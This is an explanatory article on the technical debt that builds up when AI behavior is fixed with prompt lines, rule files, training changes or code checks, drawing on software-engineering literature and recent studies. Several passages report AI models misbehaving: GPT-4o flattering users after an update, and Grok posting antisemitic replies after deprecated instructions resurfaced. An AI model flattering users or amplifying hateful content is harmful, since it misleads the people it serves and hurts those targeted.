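# Technical Debt from Accumulated Behavior Patches in AI Systems

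## What technical debt is, and what counts as a behavior patch

Technical debt is programmers' term for the extra work a quick solution creates later, when the code works but is harder to change. People who build and run AI systems use quick solutions too. When an assistant gives a bad answer, someone adds a sentence to its instructions or a few hundred examples to its training, and the complaints stop. The fixes stay in place, and after a year or two the team may no longer know which ones still do anything or what would happen if it removed one.

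### The debt metaphor

The programmer Ward Cunningham compared hasty code to debt while building WyCASH+, a program for managers of short-term investments. The team started from a working prototype and grew it, rewriting the mature parts many times. Cunningham (1992) explained the practice in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*: "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." Borrowing in this way gets a product out sooner and does no harm if the team soon rewrites the hasty parts. Otherwise, every minute spent on the not-quite-right code counts as interest, and the debt can bring a whole engineering organization to a standstill. Cunningham was defending early shipping against the habit of designing a program in full before writing any of it, which he likened to paying everything up front, so he did not mean "debt" as a reproach.

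The principal of such a debt is the work needed to remove the quick solution or replace it properly. The interest is the extra work it causes until then. Martin Fowler's *Technical Debt* (2019) gives the example of a program with a confusing module structure. A new feature would take four days if the structure were clear but takes six as things are, so the interest is two days per feature. Tidying the structure would take five days, which is the principal. Tidying first would take longer if only one feature were planned (nine days instead of six), but it would save a day over three features (17 days instead of 18). In general, clearing the debt saves time when the number of coming changes, multiplied by the interest on each, exceeds the principal.

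Fowler doubts that anyone can estimate these quantities well. He also says the metaphor is inexact, because bank interest builds up over time, while messy code slows people down only when they have to work on it. A team can therefore leave messy code alone if it is stable.

Other writers soon broadened the term. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, applies it to much more than first-time code and accepts that there can be good reasons for taking on debt. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a 2009 video, Cunningham objected to a popular reading that debt means writing poor code now and promising to clean it up later. He meant a gap between the program and what its programmers had since learned. In his view, code should express the team's current understanding, even if partial, clearly enough that someone can rework it when that understanding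 improves. This narrower sense suits AI systems rather well, because people often fix a model's behavior before they know why it went wrong.

Sculley and colleagues applied the idea of technical debt to machine learning in a 2015 paper. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) studied code comments in which developers admit to a shortcut. Of the 143 comments from language-model projects that the researchers could classify, about a fifth fell into three types new to the literature, one of which they named "model-stack workaround debt".

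### How developers set an assistant's behavior

A language model's answer depends on its training and on the text it is given, and the text is easier to change. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation or task. Coding agents, models that can edit files and run commands on their own, also read a rule file at the start of a session. This is a plain text file in the project's folder, usually with a name like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, describes such files in its documentation as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude tries to follow the instructions, but there is no guarantee that it will.

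Training changes the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text. It then uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines several weighted signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, so adding one changes how much all the others count.

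The last place to patch behavior is outside the model, in ordinary software. Claude Code lets a programmer attach a "hook", a command that runs at a fixed moment, such as before every commit (a saved set of changes in a project's history). Hooks run regardless of what the model does. Engineers use the word "harness" for everything around the model that shapes its work, including prompts, rule files, tools and automatic checks.

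### One complaint, three possible fixes

A behavior patch, or patch for short, is a change made to stop one observed failure of an AI system. It can go in the prompt, the training data or rewards, or a check outside the model.

Suppose a furniture shop runs a customer-service assistant and accepts returns for 30 days. A customer asks to return a sofa that arrived 41 days ago. The assistant promises a full refund, the returns desk refuses it, and the customer complains.

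Someone at the shop can take a few minutes to add a line to the system prompt telling the model never to promise a refund and to say that the returns desk will decide. The next customer with an old sofa then gets this cautious answer, but so does a customer with a ten-day-old lamp, who should have been told yes.

The company that trains the model could instead retrain it. For supervised fine-tuning, it would write conversations in which the assistant looks up the delivery date, compares it with the shop's policy and answers accordingly. For reinforcement learning, it would change the reward, for example by penalizing any reply that promises a refund the order record does not support. Either way, it must then test and release a new version. Retraining could work better than the prompt line, since the model might learn to check dates, while the prompt line only got it to avoid the question.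 But the model might also learn something nobody wanted, such as a general reluctance to promise customers anything.

A programmer could also leave the model unchanged and write an executable check. If the assistant pays refunds by calling a function in the shop's software, a few extra lines in that function can read the delivery date and reject any order older than 30 days, however the customer phrases the request. But this blocks only the payment. The assistant can still promise a refund, and the customer will complain when it doesn't arrive. Catching the promise would take a program that checks the wording of each reply before it is sent, which is far less reliable than comparing two dates.

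| | Prompt line | Training examples or reward | Executable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to write; works from the next conversation | As long as training, testing and release take | As long as a small piece of programming takes |
| Reach | Every conversation that loads the prompt | Every product that uses the new model | Only the event that the check covers |
| Reversal | Delete the line | Train again, or go back to an older model | Switch the check off |

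OpenAI had to use both a prompt change and a return to an older model in April 2025. On Friday the 25th, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night, which quickly softened the behavior, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. This reversal was fast because the older model already existed, but it also removed the rest of the update, including intended improvements to memory and fresher data.

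The table simplifies reach. A rule file can apply to one person, one project or a whole organization, and Claude Code can load some rules only when the agent works with matching files. Deleting a prompt line is also an easy edit, but making it doesn't show whether the old failure will come back.

### How common patching is

Some practitioners patch as a deliberate policy. Hashimoto (2026), in *My AI Adoption Journey*, uses the phrase "harness engineering" for responding to every agent mistake with a fix that keeps the agent from making it again. The fix is either a line in AGENTS.md or a purpose-built tool, often with a line in the file telling the agent about the tool. Hashimoto writes that every line in the rule file of Ghostty, a terminal program, is based on a bad agent behavior, and that the lines almost completely resolved those behaviors. In its documentation, Anthropic similarly advises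 users to add to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time.

The best figures come from *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed programmers who had changed rule files in public projects and got 99 usable responses from 2,140 delivered invitations. Respondents could choose several reasons for modifying their rules, and 78 percent chose correcting the AI's errors. Forty-eight percent said that one way they build a rule file is to add rules only when the AI makes a mistake.

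According to the paper's abstract, these developers also typically correct errors by adding new prohibitions. This claim comes from a separate analysis of rule changes in open-source projects, not from the survey. Cai and colleagues could determine the reason for 511 changes and classed 32 of them as corrections. Of those 32, 22 added a new rule when editing an old one was possible. The sample is small, and the link between corrections and prohibitions is partly due to the definition, because the researchers counted a change as a correction if it introduced a prohibition or came with a message about a fix.

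Corrections made up only 6 percent of the 511 changes. Most of the rest extended the rules to new parts of a project, supplied background or kept the rules in step with the code. Cai and colleagues attribute the gap to people remembering frustrating repairs better than routine additions. They may be right, but their method could also have missed patches. They kept only changes whose motive showed in the accompanying message or in other files changed at the same time, and someone who adds a line in irritation after a bad session may leave neither kind of evidence. Most people who maintain rule files seem to patch them, but most of what the files contain is probably not patches.

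Changing the rules seems to help at first. For 160 added or modified rules whose effects were visible in the project's files, compliance averaged 49 percent over the few commits before the change and 72 percent afterward. It peaked at 76 percent in the commit that changed the rule and fell to roughly 65 percent four or five commits later. Some of the improvement may come from programmers who corrected the project's files by hand at the same time. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) also found that the average rule file more than triples its number of instructions over its lifetime.

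### Patches and lasting requirements

A sample rule file in an Anthropic course has a section headed "Things Claude gets wrong". One line in it forbids logging the contents of requests to a claims system, because they can contain personal information. The heading suggests that the line is a patch, added after Claude made this mistake. But the reason for the rule doesn't depend on Claude, since a better model or a human programmer would also have to keep personal data out of the logs.

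One way to tell a patch from a lasting requirement is to ask what would have to change before the line could be removed. It is a patch if a better model would be enough, and a requirement if the law or the company's policy would have to change, even if a mistake by the model prompted someone to add it. In the furniture shop, the 30-day limit is a requirement and "never promise a refund" is a patch. Many lines mix the two. For example, someone may put a privacy rule in capital letters and repeat it three times because the model didn't follow the plain version. The rule is a requirement, but the capitals and repetition are a patch.

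Whether a rule is technical debt depends on how much of a burden it is to keep and how much harder it makes later changes. Being old, specific or even as peculiar as OpenAI's instruction against mentioning goblins does not by itself make a rule debt. The burden of keeping a rule can be small, but in a prompt it is rarely zero. The ugly code in Fowler's example causes no trouble while nobody touches it, but a model reads every line of its system prompt in every conversation. Anthropic advises keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines because longer files take up more of the model's context and reduce how well it follows them.

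Each line may still have been a reasonable thing to add. The furniture shop's prompt line stopped the false promises but gave the owner of the lamp a worse answer. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 18 of the 99 respondents reported that the AI often ignored their rules or that the rules had unwanted side effects. In an early assessment, OpenAI concluded that several changes in its April update had each looked beneficial alone but may have produced the flattery in combination. One of them, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, helped weaken the main signal that had been holding flattery in check. It is hard to say when a fix that makes sense locally will leave the whole system worse or harder to change.

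## How the categories of machine-learning debt apply to behavior patches

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, describes a pattern they had seen as engineers at Google. A team could build and launch a machine-learning system quickly and cheaply, but keeping it working for years was difficult and expensive. These systems made predictions, such as which advertisement to show or whether an email was spam. Each learned from past data how much weight to give its many input signals, or features. Nobody gave these systems instructions in English, so the paper's categories need some adapting to apply to prompts.

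"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" argues that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus others that a programmer can't find by reading the code, because the data also determines what the system does. Behavior patches pose a similar difficulty, since someone reading a line in a prompt can see what its author wanted but can't tell how the model will respond to it.

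### Entanglement

Entanglement means that no input is independent of the others. In a model with features x1 to xn, a change in the distribution of x1 may change how the model uses the other n − 1 features. Adding or removing a feature can have the same effect. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extend it to learning settings, the choice of training data and almost anything else a team can adjust.

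The match is exact for patches in training data or rewards. Training on refund conversations changes the same weights that the model uses for everything else, and a new reward signal shifts the balance among OpenAI's existing ones. The match is partial for a prompt line. The line doesn't change the weights, but the model reads it together with all the others, and researchers have measured interference between rules in the same prompt. The match is poor for an executable check. The date test in the furniture shop's refund function gives the same result whatever the prompt contains, although the assistant may react to the rejection in unplanned ways.

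As one defense, the paper suggests splitting a problem among separate models and combining their outputs. It warns that this creates its own entanglement, because improving one model can make the combination worse if its remaining errors coincide more often with the other models' errors. The paper also suggests watching for changes in predictions one slice of the data at a time. The shop, for example, would check replies about recent orders separately from replies about old ones. The average over all refund conversations might have improved after the patch while replies about recent orders got worse.

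### Correction cascades

A correction cascade starts when a team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one. The team trains a small second model to correct the first one's output instead of training a new model for the new problem. This is quick, but the correction depends on the first model's particular errors. If a third model corrects the second, and so on, the team can reach an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one component more accurate makes the whole system worse.

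A prompt line can have the same effect. Suppose a model overshoots requested lengths by 30 percent, so a request for 100 words gets 130. Someone adds a line telling it to aim for three quarters of the requested length, and the answers come out at about 98 words. The next version of the model hits requested lengths. With the old line still in place, a request for 100 words gets 75, and an engineer comparing the two versions could easily conclude that the new one is worse at following instructions.

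The match is exact for any patch that cancels an error by pushing the model in the opposite direction. The prompt line is, if anything, worse than a correction model, because a team can retrain a correction model on the new model's output, while somebody has to notice that the line is out of date. Prohibitions vary more. A line that forbids something the new model would never do is redundant. "Never promise a refund" does more harm, because without it a better model might check the delivery date and agree to refund the owner of the ten-day-old lamp.

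Sculley and colleagues recommend teaching the original model to tell the cases apart or accepting the cost of building a separate model. A company that trains its own language model can do either. The furniture shop rents its model, so it will usually add another line to its prompt instead.

### Undeclared consumers and unstable dependencies

An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's maintainers, perhaps by reading it from a log file. Any change to the model, even an improvement, may then break that system. Suppose the shop's accountant forecasts payouts by counting the replies in which the assistant promises a refund. Once the prompt line is in place, both the count and the forecast drop to zero.

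This category applies exactly to behavior patches, and the problem is larger when thousands of companies rent the same model. Sculley and colleagues propose access restrictions, so that a model's owners know who uses it. A model provider knows its customers, but not which quirks of the output their programs rely on. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) cites measurements of GPT-4 from 2023. Between the March and June versions, accuracy on one fixed task fell from 84 to 51 percent, and formatting changes broke programs that ran the model's code output directly. It is unclear whether patches caused any of this, but a patch to the model's formatting would have broken the same programs.

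Unstable data dependencies are the same problem from the consumer's side. A system takes in a signal that someone else may change at any time. In the paper's example, a model learns to allow for the error in a badly calibrated signal. When the signal's owners quietly correct it, the model's predictions go wrong. A prompt tuned to a vendor's model depends on that model in the same way. The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the signal, but the copy goes stale and the team has several versions to maintain. A team that rents a model can often stay on a fixed version for a while, with the same drawbacks.

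Rule files also depend on facts about the project, such as where a file is or which command runs the tests. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) is an experimental study of what happens when lines stating such facts go out of date. The principal is a one-line edit, and the interest is the extra work that a coding agent does each time it reads the outdated line. The agents recovered from the error, so the debt showed up in how they worked and not in their results. Agents reported where the wrong path had come from in only 2 of 133 runs, so the maintainer had little chance of learning that the line needed fixing.

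The match is only partial here. A spam filter cannot notice that one of its inputs is wrong, but an agent that fails to find a file can look for it elsewhere. A stale line is therefore less damaging but harder to discover.

Besides unstable inputs, Sculley and colleagues describe underused ones, which add little or nothing but stay in the system. One kind is the "legacy feature", which was useful early on until newer features made it redundant and nobody noticed. A patch that has outlived its purpose fits this description exactly. They warn that such leftovers can cause harm. In their example, a company changes its product numbers but keeps both the old and the new ones as inputs to the model. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, which the model still relied on for some products. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly leaving out one feature at a time to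 see which ones matter, and a team can do the same with prompt lines.

### Configuration debt

Configuration means the settings that determine how a system runs, such as which features it uses and how it selects data. According to Sculley and colleagues, engineers tend to treat it as an afterthought, although a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code. In their examples, the configuration has to account for a feature that was logged incorrectly for three days in September, another that isn't available before October 7, and a third that can't run alongside a fourth because the combination is too slow. Each line records a past problem, much as the lines of a patched rule file do.

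System prompts and rule files work as configuration. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), an agent can write the first version of its rule file after inspecting the project, so the file may contain lines nobody decided to add. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026), which maps older types of debt onto AI agents, includes a related category, "versioning debt", for the difficulty of tracking prompts, models, tools and settings as they change.

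The 2015 paper lists six principles for good configuration. Prompts carry the same risks as other configuration, but only three of the principles transfer easily to them. A new configuration should be easy to specify as a small change from the last one, the difference between two configurations should be easy to see, and every change should be reviewed and committed to a repository. Teams that keep prompts in version control, as programmers do with code, can satisfy all three. The other principles are that manual errors should be hard to make, that software should be able to verify basic facts about the configuration, and that unused or redundant settings should be detectable. These are harder to apply to prompts, which are written in English. A program can count the features in a model, but it can't reliably tell whether two sentences about refunds amount to the same rule.

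Some companies have not even reviewed changes to their prompts. Dingler recounts that in May 2025 a single unreviewed change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, inserted politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and announcing that changes to them would need review.

### Dead code paths and Grok's old instructions

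Engineers often try out an alternative method by adding a branch to the production code, with a switch to turn it on. Each branch takes little work to add. But ten switches allow 1,024 combinations, too many to test, and engineers rarely remove the branches they have stopped using. Sculley and colleagues call these leftovers "dead experimental codepaths". They cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code of this kind behaved unexpectedly.

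Grok had a comparable failure two months after the unreviewed change. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". In an explanation later that week, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had unexpectedly brought deprecated instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours, which means it ended at about 3 p.m. on July 8. That fits NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), which reported that the bot seemed to stop posting text answers by that afternoon. However, NPR also linked the behavior to an update over the preceding weekend, earlier than the date xAI gave.

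xAI's engineers found the responsible lines by ablation, that is, by removing parts of the instructions and observing what changed. One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third asked it to reply like a human, keep things engaging and not repeat information already in the post. By the company's account, these lines led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech. Matching the tone of a post is harmless in most conversations, which may be why nobody had seen it as dangerous. xAI deleted the deprecated code, reworked the system and published the new prompt.

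This is xAI's own account, and the company had an interest in blaming old text. It also did not explain why anyone had written the lines. The request not to repeat information seems meant to correct an annoying habit, while the line about giving offense seems to describe the personality xAI wanted. The incident is good evidence that retired instructions can be dangerous if they remain in the code, but weaker evidence about patches in particular. The review of prompt changes that xAI had promised in May might not have helped if the July update changed only the code that assembles the prompt.

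Dead code paths correspond exactly to instructions that a team has switched off but not deleted. They are a poor analogy for a line that is still in the prompt, because the model processes that line every time, even if no one remembers why it is there.

### Feedback loops

A live system can influence its own behavior through feedback loops, which are hardest to detect when they are gradual. In a direct loop, a model affects the data it will later learn from, as when people can click only on the advertisements it selected. In a hidden loop, two systems affect each other through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of two investment companies whose stock-market models react to each other's trades, so that a bug in one model changes how the other bids.

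Patches in training data can create direct feedback loops, because companies train new models partly on text from existing ones. OpenAI's trouble with goblins involved such a loop. The category fits these patches exactly but is mostly a poor fit for prompt lines, because a prompt line stays the same, whatever its results, until somebody edits it.

Web search can still close the loop. A week after the July incident, xAI described a problem with its new model, Grok 4, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. When users asked the model for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the viral meme about "MechaHitler". Jokes about the older failure had become an input to a newer model. xAI adjusted the prompts in response, using new instructions to deal with a consequence of earlier ones.

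Several of the paper's smaller categories concern supporting code, such as the "glue code" that moves data in and out of general-purpose packages, and have little to do with patches. Fixed thresholds are an exception. If the furniture shop blocks every reply that a filter scores above 0.8 as a probable refund promise, someone has to choose that number by hand, and it may be wrong for the next model. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* also describes "cultural debt" and recommends that teams reward deleting features as much as gains in accuracy.

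### Prompt debt

Several writers have since applied the idea to prompts. Dingler defines prompt debt as "the accumulated liability of prompt-based systems built with interactive methods". By interactive methods he means typing a prompt, reading an answer or two and revising until the result looks right. The liability includes prompts without owners or tests, phrases whose purpose no one remembers (such as a stray "IMPORTANT!!!"), prompts that work with only one version of a model, and quality standards that only a former employee knew. He considers this a form of the debt that Sculley and colleagues described, made worse because English sentences look self-explanatory.

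The definition of prompt debt only partly overlaps with behavior patches. It includes whole prompts, even the parts that never corrected anything, and excludes patches in training data and in ordinary software. The term is also not yet settled. Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 sources on the debt that arises when programmers use language models to write code in *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?*. They list prompt debt among several emerging categories and found no standardized benchmarks for any of this debt.

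Dingler hypothesizes that the debt builds up because prompts cost more to test than ordinary code. Running ordinary tests costs next to nothing, so programmers run them after every change. Testing a prompt means paying for model calls. Testing a one-line edit on 200 cases, with five samples per case and four calls per sample, takes 4,000 calls, while trying the new wording on a couple of examples is nearly free and takes seconds. The team sees the bill for the full tests but not the failures they would have prevented. The hypothesis is plausible, but Dingler says it still needs testing, and large suites of ordinary tests also cost money.

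### What developers admit in their comments

The largest count of prompt debt is based on comments in which programmers point out shortcomings in their own code, often marked TODO. Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, started with 93,142 Python files that use language models, which other researchers had collected from 37,944 public repositories by January 2024. After removing irrelevant files, duplicates and uninformative comments, they had 340,840 comments. A trained classifier and a keyword search identified 6,042 of these (1.8 percent) as admissions of debt. Two people then sorted a sample of 998 by hand, with substantial agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect), and found five categories specific to language models.

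| What the debt concerns | Comments (of 998) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 66 | "TODO: refine the prompt template" |
| Model settings, such as randomness or maximum length | 45 | "TODO: Make max_tokens configurable" |
| Frameworks for building on models | 43 | "TODO: Figure out pipeline prompts to avoid this" |
| Cost of using the model | 21 | "TODO calculate cost based on the whole prompt" |
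| Fine-tuning, or examples placed in the prompt | 6 | "TODO: consider few-shot examples" |

Prompt debt is the largest of the five, but it makes up only 6.6 percent of the sample, and the five together make up 18 percent. Most of what these programmers admitted had nothing to do with language models. The most frequent complaint about prompts was that they were not flexible enough, for example because someone had typed in a city name that the program should have filled in. Aljohani and Do also report that prompts made of explicit instructions are the most prone to debt, based on their being the largest group among the prompts examined. They don't show how common such prompts are in general, so the finding may only mean that most prompts consist of instructions.

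The data is also old for this subject. The researchers read only single-line comments in Python files, so they missed rule files and any prompts stored as plain text. Selvanayagam and colleagues used newer projects and a different classifier, but they judged 44 percent of the 377 comments they checked by hand to be false positives. Their examples of "model-stack workaround debt" concern faulty or missing software around the model rather than behavior patches, despite the category's name. One example is "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3". A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into the units a model processes.

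The researchers also followed comments over time. In projects built on language models, developers eventually removed 49 percent of all debt comments but only 4.2 percent of those that were the first in their file. The 4.2 percent figure was the same for software without machine learning, so it isn't peculiar to AI. Some of the remaining comments described debt that developers had already fixed.

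Comment studies have a more basic blind spot, according to Dingler, because developers can only admit debt they can see. If nobody has written down what a prompt is supposed to achieve, nobody can say that it fails, and if nobody runs tests, a regression goes unnoticed until a customer complains. Dingler concludes that most prompt debt is silent. The comment counts can't support that conclusion because they don't measure unreported debt, and he offers no estimate of his own.

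Behavior patches are especially likely to be missed in this way because the people who write them believe the work is done and have no reason to leave a TODO, which marks work that someone has put off. Whoever wrote "never promise a refund," for example, had solved a problem and would not have thought to mark the instruction as unfinished.

Dingler's paper contains a small, apparently unplanned example of silent debt. He had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for sorting support tickets and kept the highest-scoring version. The original instructions produced correct results for six of eight test tickets, and the version he kept did so for seven. But the model had mixed its own deliberations into that version, which also broke off in the middle of a guideline. Because the procedure selected by score alone, the defective instructions went into every later run.

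### A loan or a sold option

Few behavior patches are like a loan, where the borrower knows the amount and chooses to borrow it. *Everything I learned about technical debt* (2014) illustrates such a loan with a free lunch now that is repaid with 1.2 lunches in a few months. The person who writes a patch chooses the patch but usually not the later work it creates, which may be large, or practically zero if the model and the product stay the same.

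Freeman (2010), in *Bad code isn’t Technical Debt, it’s an unhedged Call Option*, compares untidy code to an option instead of a debt, an idea he credits to Chris Matts. Suppose someone pays you today for a promise to sell them 10,000 chocolate santas at 56 pence each whenever they ask, until December 10. If the market price stays low, they won't ask, and you keep the payment. If it rises to 72 pence and you have no santas in stock, you lose 16 pence on each one, or £1,600 less the payment. The option is "unhedged" because you have done nothing to limit that loss. In Freeman's view, a programmer who leaves code untidy also benefits immediately and may never have to return to it, in which case cleaning up would have been a waste. But a new client or a new regulation can suddenly make all the quick fixes expensive.

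An unhedged call option is a good description of many patches. Suppose a proper fix would take five hours and a patch takes a few minutes, but one patch in ten later causes 40 hours of work. The expected later work is four hours per patch, so patching is the better choice on average, even though one patch in ten will look like a terrible decision afterward. In a later InfoQ interview, *Is Unhedged Call Options a Better Metaphor for Bad Code?* (2014), Freeman compared a whole program to a portfolio of such options. When circumstances change, some of them come due, usually at a small cost and occasionally at a ruinous one. With 50 of these patches, the expected later work is 200 hours. A team could absorb that over several years, but patches that compensate for one model's behavior tend to fail together, in the week when the model changes.

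One reader of Freeman's post objected that options expire but unpaid debt does not. Patches are closer to debt in this respect, since a line stays in the prompt until somebody removes it. Another reader granted that the option might be the better model but thought it a worse metaphor, because most people have borrowed money and few have sold an option. He added that people rarely write bad code as deliberately as someone sells an option. Freeman answered that the right metaphor depends on the audience. He said accountants are comfortable with debt, and he wanted to scare them into paying attention.

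His main complaint was that debt is predictable and manageable. That is a fair objection to the metaphor as Cunningham and Fowler used it, but Sculley and colleagues were writing about hidden debt, which "is dangerous because it compounds silently". They acknowledged that the metaphor supplies no strict measure, and they warned that a team's continuing to move quickly does not show that it has little debt. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) similarly notes that an agent's brittle prompt is still there after the next task succeeds. Uncertainty about the size of the debt therefore doesn't undermine the 2015 version of the idea, but it does remove much of what made the original useful. Fowler could compare five days of tidying with two days of delay per feature, and nobody can make that comparison for a debt of unknown size. The claim that hidden debt compounds rests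 on Sculley and colleagues' experience at Google, since the 2015 paper contains no measurements of it.

The two comparisons suit different patches. A wrong file path in a rule file resembles a loan, because agents do a little extra work every time they need the file. The comparison is imperfect, since the agents do that work but only the maintainer can correct the path. The instruction to write three quarters of the requested length is closer to a sold option. It just takes up a few words of the prompt until the model learns to count, and then it makes the output too short.

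## How rules in the same prompt interfere with one another

Rules in a prompt are entangled because the model has to produce one answer from all of them. Adding a fortieth rule to the furniture shop's system prompt gives the model one more rule to follow and 39 new pairs of rules to reconcile.

### Contradiction, competition and reinterpretation

Suppose one line in the shop's prompt limits replies to 50 words, and months later a different employee adds another that sets a minimum of 150. The lines logically contradict each other, so no reply can satisfy both, however good the model is.

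More often, two rules are compatible, but each makes the other harder to follow. The shop might combine the 50-word limit with a rule that every reply about returns must give the delivery date, the 30-day policy and the address of the returns desk. A careful writer can fit all of that into 50 words, but a model that opens with a sentence of sympathy may reach the limit before it gives the address.

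A rule can also change how the model interprets another rule. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, tested how models write small Python functions under a list of twelve rules. One rule required preserving the numeric type of the input, so a function for octagonal numbers, which computes n(3n − 2), should return 29.75 when the input is 3.5. Another rule required raising an exception for invalid input, including "type violations". Given only the first rule, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both wrote functions that returned 29.75, but given all twelve, both wrote functions that rejected 3.5 as a type violation. Of the eleven rules added to the first, the invalid-input rule was the only one whose removal restored the right answer.

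The models' reading has some basis, since mathematicians define octagonal numbers only for whole numbers, but it overrode a decision that someone had made on this point. The conflict is hard to see because neither rule mentions the other. Mitsui asked each model five times which existing rules would conflict with the type rule, and neither model ever named the invalid-input rule. When Mitsui wrote rules that openly opposed the existing ones, one model identified nine of eleven conflicts and the other only five.

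### The interaction formula

Models sometimes break rules that have no rivals, so a broken rule is not enough to show interference. What is needed is a prediction of how often a model would follow two rules if they had no effect on each other. Let P(A) be the probability that the model follows rule A when the prompt contains only A, and P(B) the same for rule B. Let P(A and B) be the probability that it follows both when the prompt contains both. The interaction is the difference between that joint rate and the prediction:

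interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

For example, a model that follows rule A in 95 percent of its answers and rule B in 90 percent should follow both in 85.5 percent (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855). If it follows both in only 60 percent, the interaction is 0.60 − 0.855 = −0.255. A negative value means the rules conflict, and a positive value means they help each other.

In this example, the model must have become worse at following at least one of the rules, because if it still broke A in 5 percent of answers and B in 10 percent, at least 85 percent of answers would break neither. When a model already follows two rules well, combining them can lower compliance far more than it can raise it. Here, even a perfect joint rate would give an interaction of only +0.145.

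A prompt with n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten rules make 45 pairs and 39 rules make 741, too many to test by hand.

Even when rules don't interfere with one another, a model can fail to follow all of a long list. If it follows each of 39 independent rules 98 percent of the time, it follows all of them in 0.98^39, or about 45 percent, of its answers. A low rate of perfect answers therefore doesn't prove that the rules conflict. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment by Harada and colleagues whose figures make it possible to separate the two effects. GPT-4o followed a single formatting rule 94 percent of the time. With ten rules in the prompt, it followed each one 85 percent of the time on average and all ten in 21 percent of its answers. If the rules were independent, following each one 94 percent of the time would have produced perfect answers 54 percent of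 the time, while following each one 85 percent of the time would produce them 20 percent of the time. Multiplication alone therefore accounts for the drop from 94 to 54 percent, and the further drop to 21 percent came from the model following each rule less reliably when the prompt contained others.

### The stacking benchmark

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, measured how 231 pairs of instructions interact. They wrote 24 short instructions, 22 of which a program can check. For instance, the model had to output valid JSON (a strict format for passing data between programs), use at most 50 words, or include the word "therefore". They added random stacks of 1 to 20 instructions to requests for advice, with 30 stacks of each size and ten requests per stack.

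Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each followed a single instruction about 96 percent of the time. Given five instructions, they followed 82 to 85 percent of them. Given 20, Sonnet followed 60 percent, Gemini 43 percent and GPT-5-mini 20 percent. These figures are the share of individual instructions followed, not the share of responses that followed every instruction, so they would have stayed at about 96 percent if the instructions had no effect on one another.

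In one response to a prompt with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini obeyed the instruction to output JSON but broke four others. It left out the closing "Summary:" line, the heading for assumptions and the short title, and it did not write entirely in lowercase. JSON ruled out only the summary line and the heading, although Anand and Chattaraj write that it made all four impossible. JSON output can be in lowercase and can start with a short line, and their list of 15 logically impossible pairs does not pair JSON with either the lowercase or the title instruction.

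The researchers did not screen the stacks for contradictions, so no model could have scored 100 percent on the large ones. Given all 22 instructions, a model that ignored the requests for JSON, a code block, lowercase and a 50-word limit would avoid all 15 impossible pairs and could in principle follow the other 18 instructions. A model that output JSON could follow at most 12, because JSON rules out nine others and the two length rules exclude each other. Some of the decline was therefore unavoidable, and some depended on which instruction the model prioritized. GPT-5-mini's 20 percent is far below what either choice allows, so it also broke many rules it could have followed.

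Among the remaining 216 pairs, Sonnet failed badly at some that looked compatible:

| Pair of instructions | First alone | Second alone | Both together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five bullets; a section listing assumptions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Valid JSON; exactly three numbered citations | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Exactly three numbered citations; at least two named sources | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | −0.71 |
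| At most 50 words; a "Reasoning" heading before the answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | −0.60 |

In the last row, the rules simply compete for space. The first row is less clear, because Sonnet probably gave five bullets of advice and then listed its assumptions as more bullets, which the checking program also counted. Many readers would accept that answer, since "exactly five bullets" could easily refer to the advice alone. The third row depends on the least reliable of the checkers that the researchers audited fully, which agreed with people on only 12 of 15 responses.

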